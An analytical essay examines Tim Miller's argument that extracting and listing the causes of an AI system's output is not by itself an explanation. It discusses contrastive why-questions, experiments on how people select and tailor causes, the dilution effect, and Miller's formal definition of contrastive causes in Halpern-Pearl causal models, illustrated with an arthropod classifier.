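# Tim Miller's argument that causal attribution is not by itself an explanation

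## Causes, causal attribution and why-questions

Explainable artificial intelligence research tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output, for example why it turned down a loan application or marked a scan as showing a tumour. Much of this work identifies what in the system or its input caused the output. Tim Miller argued in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that this is only part of explaining an output, because a person can receive a correct account of the causes and still not have an explanation.

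Miller, then a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, reviewed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. His survey presents a selection of them to AI researchers who, he thought, were mostly relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. A preprint appeared in 2017, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the final version in 2019.

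Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s built explanation modules into expert systems, which are programs that reason with hand-written rules. Interest in explainable AI then faded, and it revived when people began to distrust the decisions of newer systems whose workings they could not follow. The revival produced many algorithms but fewer studies of the people meant to use them. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, checked the reading list of a 2017 workshop on the subject. Of the 17 papers about explainable AI, eleven cited no social-science research on how people explain things, and one built its algorithm on such research. Fourteen of the 17 had a method or model to evaluate, and four of those used data from studies of human behaviour in the evaluation. The scan was small, admittedly light, and crude. The team behind LIME, a popular tool for explaining the outputs of classifiers,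 scored zero for drawing on social science, although it had run a series of experiments with people.

### Why any event has very many causes

When two events C and E have both happened, E depends counterfactually on C if E would not have happened without C. In *Counterfactuals and Causation*, Collins, Hall and Paul say this idea is the clear favourite among philosophers who want to account for causation in terms of what happens and the laws that govern it. In *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, Bas van Fraassen gives the example of a plant that dies after someone sprays it with defoliant. If nobody had sprayed it and all else had been the same, the plant would have lived, so its death depends counterfactually on the spraying. A cause need not guarantee its effect. The defoliant in van Fraassen's example works only nine times in ten, but the spraying still caused the plant's death.

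There is some evidence that people judge causes in this way. Miller describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and colleagues in which participants watched two balls collide near a gate and had to work out what would have happened without the collision. Eye tracking showed them looking along the path one of the balls would have taken.

The simple test fails when there is a backup cause. In one of Miller's examples, a man presses the remote lock of his car just after his wife has unlocked the door with the key. Her key unlocked the door, but if she had not used it, the remote would have unlocked it a moment later, so the simple test does not count her key as a cause. Philosophers have worked extensively on repairing the test for such cases, and the formal causal models that Miller later used include one of these repairs. The simple version is adequate for most everyday purposes.

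Under this test, an event has many causes. David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, describes a car crash on an icy road. The car had a bald tyre and a drunk driver, the corner was blind, and another car was coming. If any one of these factors had been absent, the crash would not have happened, or would have been much less likely. Lewis also counts the causes of these factors as causes of the crash, including the upbringing that made the driver reckless, the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother.

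Careful counting cannot settle the matter either. Between the blind corner and the impact, the car swerved and skidded, and then the driver braked and made things worse. There are further stages between any two of these. The bald tyre can be counted as one cause or as two, the bald inner half and the bald outer half. Lewis concludes that there is no single right way to divide a causal history, though some ways are more natural than others. The whole history is also more than anyone could know, let alone tell.

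People do not try to give an event's whole causal history when they explain it. The psychologists Lombrozo and Vasilyeva, in *Causal Explanation* (a review chapter with the same title as Lewis's essay), point out that nobody explains today's inflation rate by citing the big bang. Oxygen is a cause of every wildfire in California, but it would be odd to mention it to someone who asked how last week's fire began.

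The causes people mention depend on who is speaking. The standard illustration comes from Norwood Russell Hanson's *Patterns of discovery* (1958). After a fatal road accident, a physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. All four could be right if the shrubs hid the bend, the driver was not paying attention, the defective brakes failed to stop the vehicle in time, and the victim bled to death.

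Van Fraassen adds that the planner takes the state of the vehicle as given and considers how the road could have been different, while the mechanic takes the road as given and considers the brakes. Lewis would say that when one person calls the bald tyre "the cause" of the crash and another says it was the drink, they disagree only about which part of the causal history matters most for the inquiry at hand.

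### Causal attribution, in people and in programs

The term "causal attribution" comes from social psychology, where it refers to how ordinary people assign causes to the actions they see. Fritz Heider, who founded this line of research, studied the causes people perceive, whether or not these are the real ones. In a famous 1944 experiment, Heider and Marianne Simmel showed participants a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and asked them to describe it. The participants talked about the shapes as if they were people, with intentions, emotions and personalities. Heider also distinguished between causes that lie in the person who acts and causes that lie in the situation, which was the distinction later researchers took up most eagerly.

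In 1967, Harold Kelley proposed the covariation model of how people attribute causes. In this model, people look for the factor that is present when the effect occurs and absent when it does not. If a diner storms out of a restaurant, other diners do the same, and this diner is calm elsewhere, observers will blame the restaurant. The model was very influential, but it has not lasted as a general theory. People can identify a cause from a single case, which gives them nothing to correlate, and Miller and colleagues advise AI researchers not to build on the model.

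Psychologists in this tradition treat attribution as the part of explaining in which a person works out what the causes were. Miller applies this idea to machines. He defines causal attribution most plainly in a later paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), as the process of extracting the causes, or the main causes, of a decision or action. In the survey, he has in mind a system that extracts a chain of causes and also displays it to someone. Causal attribution in this sense means identifying and presenting the causes of an event, whatever question anyone asked.

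Heider's observers cannot see into the people they watch, so they have to guess at causes and may guess wrong. A program that reports on its own decision does not have to guess, at least in principle, because the causes are in its own workings. Miller goes further and says that such a program is certain of them. That is fair for a system that follows explicit rules, but much more optimistic for a large neural network, where finding out which parts of the computation mattered is a research problem.

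Feature attribution is narrower than causal attribution, despite the similar name. A feature attribution method gives each input of a model a score for its share in an output. For a loan decision, it might give income a large score and postcode a small one. LIME, Miller's own example of causal attribution in AI, is one such method. But causal attribution does not require scores. An expert system that prints the rules it applied, in order, presents the causes of its conclusion without scoring its inputs. Feature scores also may not identify causes at all, depending on how the method computes them.

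### Why-questions, facts and foils

Miller treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Following the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, he analyzes a why-question as a yes-or-no question with "why" in front of it. "Why did the conductor warp?" contains the question "Did the conductor warp?", and anyone who asks the first assumes that the answer to the second is yes. If the conductor did not warp, there is nothing to explain, and the right response is to correct the questioner.

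Miller applies this definition to everyday explanations of particular events and decisions, and only secondarily to explanations of general laws. He leaves out non-causal explanations, such as explaining what somebody meant by a remark. He also treats explaining as something that happens between people. The psychologist Denis Hilton, whom Miller and colleagues quote, noted that the verb "explain" takes three terms, since someone explains something to someone. Miller calls whoever gives the explanation the explainer and whoever receives it the explainee.

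Bromberger's analysis misses that people can use the same why-question to ask different things, even when they take the same facts for granted. Van Fraassen shows this with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" One person may want to know why Adam ate the apple and not some other fruit in the garden. Another may want to know why he ate it when he could have handed it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a reasonable answer for the second person, but it doesn't help the first, since a pear would have dealt with the hunger just as well.

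Miller takes the terms "fact" and "foil" from the philosopher Peter Lipton. The fact is the event that the question is about, here Adam's eating the apple. The foil is the alternative that did not happen and that the questioner contrasts with the fact, such as Adam's eating a pear. A question that states both has the form "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil. Speakers often leave the foil out and rely on tone or context to convey it. Miller agrees with most of the authors he surveyed that every why-question has a foil, stated or implied, although some philosophers deny this.

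### The arthropod classifier

Miller illustrates these ideas with a hypothetical program that sorts pictures of arthropods, the animal group that includes insects and spiders. In his example, entomologists use it to classify their research data. The program is highly accurate and classifies animals by five features.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
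| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

Miller calls this a simple lay model, and a zoologist would object to parts of it (most beetles have four wings, the front pair hardened into covers). These errors don't affect the example, because it is about a program that uses the table.

Suppose the program labels image J a spider, and a user asks why it did not label it a beetle. The label "Spider" is the fact and "Beetle" is the foil. The causes of the "Spider" label are the features in the first row of the table.

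The example also helps clarify the word "counterfactual", which writers use in two senses, often causing confusion in this literature. In discussions of causation, the counterfactual case is one in which the cause is missing, so we ask what the program would have done if the animal in image J did not have eight legs. In discussions of explanation, some authors use the word for a different outcome, such as the program labeling image J a beetle. Miller keeps "counterfactual" for the missing cause and calls the different outcome the "foil".

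Even in a program this simple, changing a cause of the label "spider" may not be enough to produce the label "beetle". If image J had shown six legs, with everything else unchanged, the program would not have labelled it a spider, so the label depends counterfactually on the eight legs. But the program would not have labelled it a beetle either, because no row of the table has six legs, eight eyes and no wings. In the version of the example that Miller later formalised, the output for such an animal is "Unknown". To get "beetle", one would have to change the number of legs, the number and kind of eyes, and the number of wings, leaving only the missing stinger as it was.

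## Miller's argument that listing causes does not explain

Miller never sets out the argument in one place. He states the conclusion in a short passage early in his survey and scatters the reasons for it over the introduction and the later chapters. In order, the steps are these:

1. To explain something is to answer somebody's why-question about it.
2. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else, even when they do not name the something else.
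3. A cause helps to answer such a question only if it accounts for the difference between the fact and the foil.
4. Several causes usually pass that test, and people expect to hear only one or two. The explainer chooses these by further criteria, such as how unusual a cause is.
5. The explainer also leaves out what the explainee already knows, and the explainee may question or dispute the answer.
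6. A person or program that only extracts the causes of an event and displays them has done none of this.

The conclusion is that causal attribution is not by itself an explanation.

Miller's argument depends heavily on the definition of explanation in its first step. Lewis held that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history, and by that definition a full list of causes would explain very well. Miller quotes Lewis with approval but adds that the information must answer the explainee's question.

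### Never an explanation, or often not one

Miller writes that displaying a causal chain to someone is "causal attribution, not (necessarily) an explanation". This could mean that displaying causes often fails to explain but sometimes succeeds, or, if the word in brackets is ignored, it could make the stronger claim that displaying causes never explains. In the passage's heading, Miller states without qualification that causal attribution is not causal explanation. He grants that people could use a displayed chain to work out an explanation for themselves, but he denies that anyone has then given them one.

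Simple cases are a problem for the strong reading. Suppose a greenhouse controller uses only the temperature, and opens a vent whenever it passes 30 degrees. A gardener asks why the vent opened rather than staying shut, and the controller displays everything that led to the decision, which is a temperature of 34 degrees. That is a complete list of the causes inside the controller, and it also answers the question.

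A defender of the strong reading could reply that giving an explanation means responding to what someone asked, and that the controller answered the gardener's question only by luck, since it would have displayed the same information whatever the gardener wanted to know. This is a reasonable way to use the words "give an explanation", but it turns the strong reading into a claim about what those words mean. No experiment could count against that claim, and the gardener has little reason to care whether it is true.

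The weak reading is an empirical claim about people. Miller's main reason for it is that lay users cannot be expected to interpret the causal chain of most AI models, no matter how well it is presented. This reason does not cover expert users. A programmer looking for a bug may want the whole chain, and so may some of the entomologists in Miller's arthropod example. But the weak reading is enough to support Miller's practical advice that researchers who have extracted the causes of an output still have work to do before they have explained it to most people.

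### How the foil picks out the relevant causes

Miller uses "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" as an example of a question with several possible foils. The person asking might wonder why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why she, rather than Michael, opened it.

As with Adam and the apple, an answer that suits one of these foils may not suit the others. "Because she was hot" is a good answer for someone who expected Elizabeth to leave the door closed. Someone who expected her to open the window instead needs a fact about the door and the window, perhaps that the window was stuck. If Michael was as hot as Elizabeth, someone who expected him to get up needs a difference between them, perhaps that she was sitting nearer the door. Miller adds a fourth foil, that she could have turned on the air conditioning, and "because she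 was hot" doesn't explain why she opened the door instead.

When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly answered, by mistake or as a joke, that that's where the money is. Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, point out that this explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the person asking surely wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them.

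Peter Lipton turned the idea into a rule he called the Difference Condition. To explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P for which there was no corresponding event in the history of not-Q. A corresponding event is, roughly, one that would have played the same part in causing Q as the cited cause played in causing P. Elizabeth's being hot meets the condition if Michael was comfortable, but not if he was also hot, because his being hot would be the corresponding event.

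The rule also determines which causes count as explanations in the arthropod classifier. Suppose the program labels an image "Spider" when the user expected "Beetle". The missing stinger helped produce the label, but it cannot explain the difference because beetles have no stinger either. The eight legs can explain it, because beetles have six. If the program labels an image "Fly" when the user expected "Beetle", the number of legs cannot explain the difference, since flies also have six. In Miller's table, flies and beetles differ only in the number of eyes, so the full explanation is that the program found five eyes instead of two.

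A cause left out in this way is still a cause. Hilton, whose work Miller follows closely, distinguished between discounting a cause and backgrounding it. An investigator discounts a possible cause when better evidence for a rival leads them to stop believing that it brought the event about. An explainer backgrounds a cause by leaving it out because it isn't relevant to the question, for example when the foil has it too. A program that prints every cause may have done all the discounting needed to work out what happened, but none of the backgrounding involved in explaining it.

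Miller's main experimental evidence for contrast in classification comes from a 2017 study by Chin-Parker and Cantelon. They asked some participants to describe particular robots and others to explain why a robot belonged to its category. Those who described robots mentioned significantly more features overall, while those who explained concentrated on diagnostic features, which set one category apart from another, and neglected merely typical ones. According to Besch and Gerstenberg, the unstated alternative category also affected how well people learned the categories and applied them to new cases.

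This is good evidence that people do something different when they explain than when they describe, and a full list of features looks much more like a description. But Chin-Parker and Cantelon studied people giving explanations. Someone who explains briefly might still welcome a longer account from somebody else, so the result does not show that the longer account would have failed as an explanation.

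Explanations of physical events show a similar effect. In an experiment reported in *How contrast situations affect the assignment of causality in symmetric physical settings*, participants explained why an object floats in a liquid. When they had a second situation to compare it with, the share who explained the floating by a contrast rose from 35.5% to 64.4%, and the share who cited individual properties such as density or weight fell from 46.1% to 18.5%. An explicit contrast therefore changes which causes people mention. The 35.5% figure is awkward for Miller, though, because it means that most people without an explicit contrast did not explain by contrast. He could reply that they had an unstated foil in mind, such as the object sinking, and these percentages cannot rule that out.

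Since people often leave the foil unstated, an explainer has to guess it. Miller thinks the foil is usually whatever the questioner expected to happen, because people mostly ask about things that surprise them. Besch and Gerstenberg tested this with 200 participants and 15 short scenarios. In one set of scenarios, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. She could have left it closed or turned on the air conditioning, or Frank could have opened it. One group of participants chose the foil they thought the questioner had in mind. Of the three other groups, one judged what could happen next before learning what Sally did, another judged which alternative was closest to what happened, and the third judged what could have happened instead.

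The last of these judgements predicted the choice of foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for expectations formed beforehand. This supports Miller's account but also corrects it, since people seem to update their idea of what was surprising once they know what happened. In one version, only Frank wants cooler air, and the air outside is hotter than the air inside. Readers might first expect Frank to do something. When they learn that Sally has opened the window, they may suppose that she was trying to do him a favour and wonder why she didn't use the air conditioning.

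Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. A model guessing among the three options would match the most common human choice in about five of the 15 scenarios. Qwen2.5-7B matched it in five, Mistral-7B in six, GPT-5.2 in ten and Llama-3.1-70B in twelve. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores are a poor guide to what current ones can do. Every option participants could choose was a foil, so the human results show how people pick a foil, but not whether every why-question has one.

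### How people choose among the relevant causes

Specifying a foil often still leaves too many causes to mention. A spider and a beetle differ in four of the five features in the arthropod table, and any of the four could be part of an answer to "Why spider rather than beetle?" The philosopher Germund Hesslow thought the best explanation highlights the greatest number of differences between the two cases, which would favour mentioning all four. But the program in Miller's imagined dialogue mentions only the legs.

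For ordinary events the surplus is much larger. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs about a Mr Jones, who dies when a teenager on drugs drives a truck into his car. Hilton's diagram of the causes in this story has more than 20 events and 30 causal links, all relevant to the accident. People who explain the accident mention only a few of these.

Miller surveys several criteria that people use to choose among causes. The best known is abnormality. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere were both necessary for the explosion. The seals are a much better explanation because most shuttles do not have faulty seals, whereas oxygen is present at every launch, including the successful ones. Hilton noted that this is so even though the seals are the less certain cause. Investigators had to infer that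 the seals were to blame, while nobody doubts that oxygen was present. A program that ranked causes by certainty would therefore put oxygen first.

The theory behind this example comes from Hilton and Slugoski's *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (1986). They reinterpreted the information that Kelley's covariation model uses, such as whether other diners also stormed out of the restaurant. In their view, this information supplies contrast cases, and how people interpret it depends on what they already know about the world. In their first experiment, world knowledge affected how informative people found it. In their second, these differences in informativeness predicted which causes people named.

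Kahneman and Tversky also found a preference for the unusual. Some of their participants read that Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home to enjoy the view, and others that he had left work early. When asked to imagine being his family and complete a sentence beginning "if only", each group was more likely than the other to wish away the unusual event in its own version. When participants imagined being the teenage truck driver's family, they more often wished away something he had done. These participants were imagining how the accident could have been avoided, and nobody had asked them to explain it. Miller treats the two as closely related, which is plausible because the same features tend to matter in both.

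Intention can matter more than abnormality. Hilton and colleagues described an accident on an icy road and varied how the water had got there. Participants rated somebody deliberately spraying the road as the best explanation of the accident, somebody accidentally spilling water as the next best, and a storm as the worst. Miller also gives the example of a death by poisoning. If the poison got into the meal by accident, it makes sense for the explanation to stop at the poison, but if a murderer put it there, people will trace the death back to the murderer.

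Lipton argued that people prefer necessary causes. Suppose beetles of some species grow unusually long wings only at a certain temperature, and only if they have either of two mutations. A beetle with the first mutation has grown long wings. The mutation is a cause, but only the temperature was necessary, because the second mutation would have had the same effect as the first. On Lipton's view, the temperature is therefore the better explanation, even for someone who knows which mutation the beetle has. The philosopher James Woodward emphasized sufficiency instead. If a third mutation produced long wings at any temperature, people would prefer to cite that one, because it would be sufficient by itself.

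Robustness is a related criterion. A cause is robust if it would still have produced the effect in somewhat different conditions. If a house full of gas explodes when someone strikes a match, the gas is a more robust cause than the match, because a cigarette or a spark from a light switch would also have set it off.

Computer scientists have a measure that captures part of this. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern define the responsibility of a cause for an effect as

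$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the effect depends on that cause alone. Suppose a committee of five passes a motion by three votes to two. Each vote in favour was decisive, so N is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the committee passes it by five votes to none, two other members would have to switch sides before any one vote was decisive, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/3. Gerstenberg and Lagnado had teams of people count triangles in pictures and then rate how responsible each player was for the team's result. This measure predicted the ratings better than the simple test of whether the result would have changed without that player.

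Which causes people find explanatory depends on the kind of event too. If Fred goes to a restaurant, people think his hunger explains it better than the money in his pocket. If Fred wants a coffee and fails to get one, his lack of money matters much more to the explanation.

These criteria can conflict, and Miller gives no general rule for combining them. Some are also hard to apply to a program. Having eight legs is normal for a spider, for example, and Miller admits that abnormal events could be hard to identify in some kinds of model. The experiments also do not establish his conclusion. Participants in the icy-road study rated causes that the experimenters had already singled out. The study is therefore evidence about which single cause people prefer, but it does not establish whether people given all the causes would have thought the accident unexplained.

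### What the explainee already knows

Two people can ask the same question with the same foil and still need different answers, because they know different things. Miller takes this part of the argument from Hilton's conversational model. In *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation* (1991), Hilton said the model emphasises counterfactual reasoning, contrast cases and the constraints of conversation, and he used it to organise earlier theories of causal attribution.

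Hilton's model has two stages. The explainer first diagnoses the cause of an event, then conveys an explanation to someone in order to resolve a puzzle for that person by filling a gap in their knowledge. Hilton distinguishes explaining from attributing causes because explaining requires an explainee with a particular gap, while diagnosis requires only the event and someone to investigate it.

Hilton argued that because the second stage is a conversation, it follows the rules of cooperative conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice grouped these rules, or maxims, under four headings. The most relevant here are the maxims of quantity, which require speakers to give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, and the maxim of relation, which requires them to be relevant. The other two groups concern saying only what one believes and has evidence for, and saying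 it clearly. A speaker who follows these maxims will not tell people what they already know. Oxygen is a poor explanation of the Challenger disaster for this reason as well, because everyone who asks already knows there is oxygen in the air.

Miller concludes that an explainer should not cite causes that the explainee already knows. However, someone can know a fact without knowing that it was a cause. An engineer might have known for months that the shuttle's seals were faulty and still learn something from hearing that they caused the explosion.

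The main experimental support comes from Slugoski and colleagues (1993), in *Attribution in Conversational Context*. They gave participants a police report about George, a boy charged with assault after a fight at school. The report described both George and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then explained the assault to a researcher posing as another participant. Some believed that this person already knew about George, some that the person knew about the circumstances, and some that the person knew about neither.

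Slugoski and colleagues found in a first experiment that participants picked out as the cause whatever the other person did not know. In a second, they repeated the finding and showed that speakers change their explanation of the same event for listeners with different knowledge. They also measured self-monitoring, the tendency to watch and adjust how one comes across to others. Some earlier researchers had predicted that people high in self-monitoring would tailor their explanations more. If anything, they tailored them less, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on an unusual talent for reading an audience.

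Of the studies Miller relies on, this one comes closest to his conclusion. Every participant had read the same report, so they all had the same causes to choose from, but their explanations changed with the listener. They could not have decided which cause to mention from a list of the fight's causes alone. The study doesn't show how a listener would have reacted to hearing all the causes. Someone who already knew about George and then heard about both George and the circumstances would still have learned something new, and might have been satisfied.

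People also adjust their explanations to what they think interests their audience. In *Telling what they want to know*, college students explained mass murders on a questionnaire that identified the researcher as either a social scientist or a personality psychologist, and they gave causes that fit the researcher's presumed interests. Both kinds of researcher could have known equally little about the murders, so the students seem to have followed Grice's maxim of relation and not only his maxims of quantity.

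In the last part of the conversation, the explainee can respond. In Miller's arthropod dialogue, the program first answers that the animal has eight legs, like a spider, while beetles have six. The user asks how the program knows there are eight legs, and it highlights them on the image. The user then asks how it learned that spiders have eight legs, and it cites the images it trained on. Finally, the user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program replies that it only classifies arthropods. Each short answer addresses a doubt that the previous one left or created.

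Miller cites research by Charles Antaki and Ivan Leudar, who found that most of the statements people make while explaining support claims. Speakers give a cause and then defend the claim that it was present. This step matters least for the conclusion, however, because Miller says only that the two people may interact and argue, and a good answer to a simple question might not need any follow-up. A user could also question a displayed list of causes if the program let them click on an entry to see its source.

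### Whether irrelevant causes weaken the relevant ones

Miller objects that a full list of causes leaves the explainee to find the relevant ones. He adds that the less relevant parts of a causal chain will probably dilute the parts that are crucial to the question. The evidence is what psychologists call the dilution effect, in which people who make a prediction from useful information make a less extreme one when useless information is added.

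Miller relies on an experiment that Tetlock and Boettger reported in *Accountability* (1989). They had 160 undergraduates make predictions about people from short descriptions, with ten undergraduates in each condition. One task was to predict the grade point average of a student named Robert. Some participants learned only how many hours a week Robert studied, either 3 or 31. Others also learned, for instance, that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, that he called himself cheerful, and that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months.

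The researchers went to some trouble to make sure that these details were useless. At least 80% of the people in a pretest had to judge each detail to be of no value for predicting grades. A second group confirmed that the details were still useless in combination, and a third that they did not suggest average grades, which would have made a more moderate prediction perfectly sensible. Yet the students who read them predicted better grades for the Robert who studied 3 hours, and worse grades for the Robert who studied 31, than the students who knew only his hours. (Miller calls this student David, who is in fact a psychotherapy patient in the experiment's other task.)

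Miller leaves out the main subject of Tetlock and Boettger's study, which was accountability. Some participants expected to have to justify their views to others. In earlier studies, this had made people more careful and less prone to several kinds of bias, but here it made the dilution worse. The accountable students made more use of both useful and useless information, and were no better at telling the two apart. If this carries over to explanations, long lists of causes would do the most harm to people who have to defend their decisions, such as a loan officer who must justify turning somebody down.

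The dilution effect may not carry over to explanations. The students were making predictions rather than receiving an explanation. Robert's tennis is also not a cause of his grades, whereas every entry in a correct causal chain is a cause of the output, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Miller's analogy depends on why dilution happens. Earlier researchers thought that people judge how closely Robert resembles their picture of a student with bad grades, and that any extra detail weakens the resemblance. Miller prefers a conversational explanation, in which people assume that nobody would have mentioned the tennis unless it mattered.

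A follow-up that Miller describes gives some support to the conversational explanation. Tetlock and colleagues told some participants that the details had been picked at random from facts about the person, not for their relevance. The dilution effect disappeared in this group.

Miller rightly takes this as evidence that Grice's maxims matter in explanation, but it also suggests a way around his complaint. Like the participants who knew about the random selection, a user who knows that a program prints every cause of every decision has no reason to think that anyone chose an item for its relevance. If the conversational explanation is right, clearly labeling the list as complete and unsorted could prevent much of the dilution, though the user would still have to find the relevant causes.

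The effect itself is now in doubt as well. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) repeated the grade prediction task with 796 participants in a preregistered study, *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*. They used a strong contrast between good and bad students and varied the useless details, which again included the student describing himself as cheerful, but found no evidence of dilution. One failed replication does not settle whether the effect exists elsewhere, but this one had a far larger sample than Tetlock and Boettger's study and tested the kind of prediction that Miller cites.

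Without the dilution effect, Miller can still object that a full list of causes is long, that much of it is irrelevant, and that most people cannot pick out the part that answers their question. But he has much less reason to say that the irrelevant causes weaken the relevant ones once a person has found them.

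## Contrastive explanation defined in a causal model

Miller's survey leaves readers to judge which causes answer a contrastive question. In the published version of *Contrastive Explanation* (2021), Miller gives a mathematical definition, so that an explainer who knows exactly how a program works can calculate the answer. He builds on two 2005 papers by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, one defining causes and the other explanations.

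### Causal models and actual causes

A causal model consists of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with a function that determines its value from the other variables. In Miller's model of the arthropod classifier, the endogenous variables are the five features and the output, and one exogenous variable represents the animal in the image and determines the features. The function for the output is the table of arthropods. For example, six legs, a stinger, five eyes, compound eyes and four wings give "Bee", and any combination missing from the table gives "Unknown".

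This model describes the program, which works out the label from the legs, so in the model the legs are a cause of the label. This isn't true in nature, where an animal's genes make it a spider and also give it eight legs.

A context $u$ gives a value to each exogenous variable, and Miller calls a model together with a context a situation, written $(M,u)$. A situation fixes the value of every variable. It also fixes what would happen if somebody changed one, because we can replace that variable's function with a constant and recalculate the rest. For an image of a bee, for example,

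$$(M,u)\models[\text{wings}\leftarrow 2]\,(\text{output}=\text{Unknown})$$

In words, if somebody set the number of wings to two in this situation, the output would be "Unknown".

For causes, Miller uses a definition that Halpern revised in 2015. Let $X=x$ stand for one or more events, where an event is a variable having a particular value. Then $X=x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ in the situation $(M,u)$ under these conditions:

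- AC1: $X=x$ and $\varphi$ are both true in $(M,u)$.
- AC2: There are variables $H$, with actual values $h$, and another setting $x'$ of $X$ such that $(M,u)\models[X\leftarrow x',H\leftarrow h]\,\neg\varphi$. In words, $\varphi$ would have been false if $X$ had had other values while the variables in $H$ kept the values they really had.
- AC3: No smaller part of $X=x$ meets AC1 and AC2, so the cause contains nothing unnecessary.

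If $H$ is empty, AC2 just tests whether the effect depends counterfactually on the cause. Holding some variables fixed lets AC2 identify a cause even when there is a backup, such as the husband's remote in Miller's example of the car door. The remote did not unlock the door, because his wife's key already had. If we hold that fixed and take away the key, the door stays locked, so her key is an actual cause.

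AC3 allows for causes with several parts. Miller extends the classifier with a check that compares its label with one someone added by hand. The check gives "Fail" if the labels conflict and "Pass" otherwise, and a missing or unknown label cannot conflict with another. Suppose an image shows a spider with seven legs, and nobody has labelled it by hand. The program outputs "Unknown" and the check gives "Pass". Changing only the legs to eight, or only adding a label by hand, would still give "Pass". Doing both could give "Fail", for instance if the program outputs "Spider" and the added label is "Beetle". The seven legs and the missing label together are one actual cause of "Pass", and Miller calls each a partial cause.

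The label "Bee" is simpler. If we change any one of the bee's five features, the resulting combination is not in the table and the output is no longer "Bee". Each feature is therefore an actual cause by itself, and a complete causal attribution lists all five.

### Why "Bee" rather than "Fly"

Miller defines a contrastive cause as a pair, $\langle X=x,\;X=y\rangle$. The first half contains events that happened, and the second half gives the values that the same variables would have had if the foil had come about. For a fact $\varphi$ and a foil $\psi$, the conditions are:

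- CC1: $X=x$ is a partial cause of $\varphi$ in $(M,u)$.
- CC2: $\psi$ is false in $(M,u)$.
- CC3: By setting some variables $Z$ to values $z$, one can reach a hypothetical situation $(M_{Z\leftarrow z},u)$ in which $X=y$ is a partial cause of $\psi$.
- CC4: $(X=x)\cap(X=y)=\emptyset$. In words, the two halves share no event, so every variable in the pair has a different value in each half.
- CC5: $X$ is maximal, which means that nobody could add another variable and still meet CC1 to CC4.

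CC4 is Miller's version of Lipton's Difference Condition. CC3 rules out impossible foils. For example, if someone asks why the program did not label the image "Scorpion", there is no difference to cite, and the right response is that the program has no such label.

For "Why Bee rather than Fly?", Miller finds two contrastive causes:

$$\langle\text{stinger}=\text{yes},\;\text{stinger}=\text{no}\rangle \qquad \langle\text{wings}=4,\;\text{wings}=2\rangle$$

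The legs, the number of eyes and the compound eyes are causes of "Bee", but they fail CC4 because flies have the same values. With "Beetle" as the foil, three features differ, because beetles also have fewer eyes. With "Spider" as the foil, all five features differ, so the contrastive answer contains every cause in the full attribution.

A distant foil therefore removes no features from the explanation. In the preprint, Miller suggests that people usually choose close foils, so they are more likely to ask "Why crow rather than magpie?" than "Why crow rather than emu?" That is plausible, but it makes the length of the explanation depend on who is asking. If someone expected "Spider", the definition doesn't narrow down the five features, and the explainer has to choose among them using other criteria, such as abnormality.

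### Whether the cited difference would produce the foil

If only the bee's wings change, from four to two, it has a stinger and two wings. That matches no row of the table, so the output is "Unknown", not "Fly". Removing only the stinger also gives "Unknown". It takes both changes to get "Fly". "Four wings instead of two" meets all of Miller's conditions for a contrastive cause, but having two wings alone would not have brought about the foil.

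Miller has a theorem that allows for this. Take all the contrastive causes of a fact and a foil, and choose as many of them as can hold together without conflict. Call the combined pair $\langle X=x,\;X=y\rangle$. His Theorem 1 is that

$$(M,u)\models[X\leftarrow y]\,\psi \qquad\text{and}\qquad (M,u)\models[X\leftarrow y]\,\neg\varphi$$

In words, if we gave all these variables their values from the second half, the foil would come true and the fact would not. For the bee, changing both the stinger and the wings gives "Fly". The theorem does not cover a single contrastive cause from the set.

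Miller offers the theorem as evidence that his definition agrees with Hesslow's conditions for an adequate explanation. Hesslow thought of explaining as comparing one object with a reference class of others. His example is a barn that catches fire after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay. The cigarette adequately explains why this barn burned when other barns did not, because this barn would not have burned without it and the others would have burned if the same thing had happened in them. Oxygen is also a cause of the fire, but it is not an adequate explanation, because the other barns contain oxygen and have not burned.

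The bee can be compared with a fly in the same way. Without its four wings, the bee would not have been labeled "Bee", so the wings meet one of Hesslow's conditions. They fail the other, because a fly with four wings and no stinger would be labeled "Unknown". The stinger fails that condition too, because a fly with a stinger would also need four wings to be labeled "Bee". So by Hesslow's standard, the stinger and the wings adequately explain the label only when taken together.

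Miller does not always hold explanations to this standard. He follows Lipton in thinking that people can answer a "rather than" question without knowing all the causes. In his example, someone who knows only how many wings the animal has can still answer "Why Bee rather than Fly?" by saying that it has four wings and a fly would have two. Miller considers this answer perfectly satisfactory. It reports a real difference, which may be all that a curious entomologist wants, but it would mislead a user who wants to know what would have made the program output "Fly".

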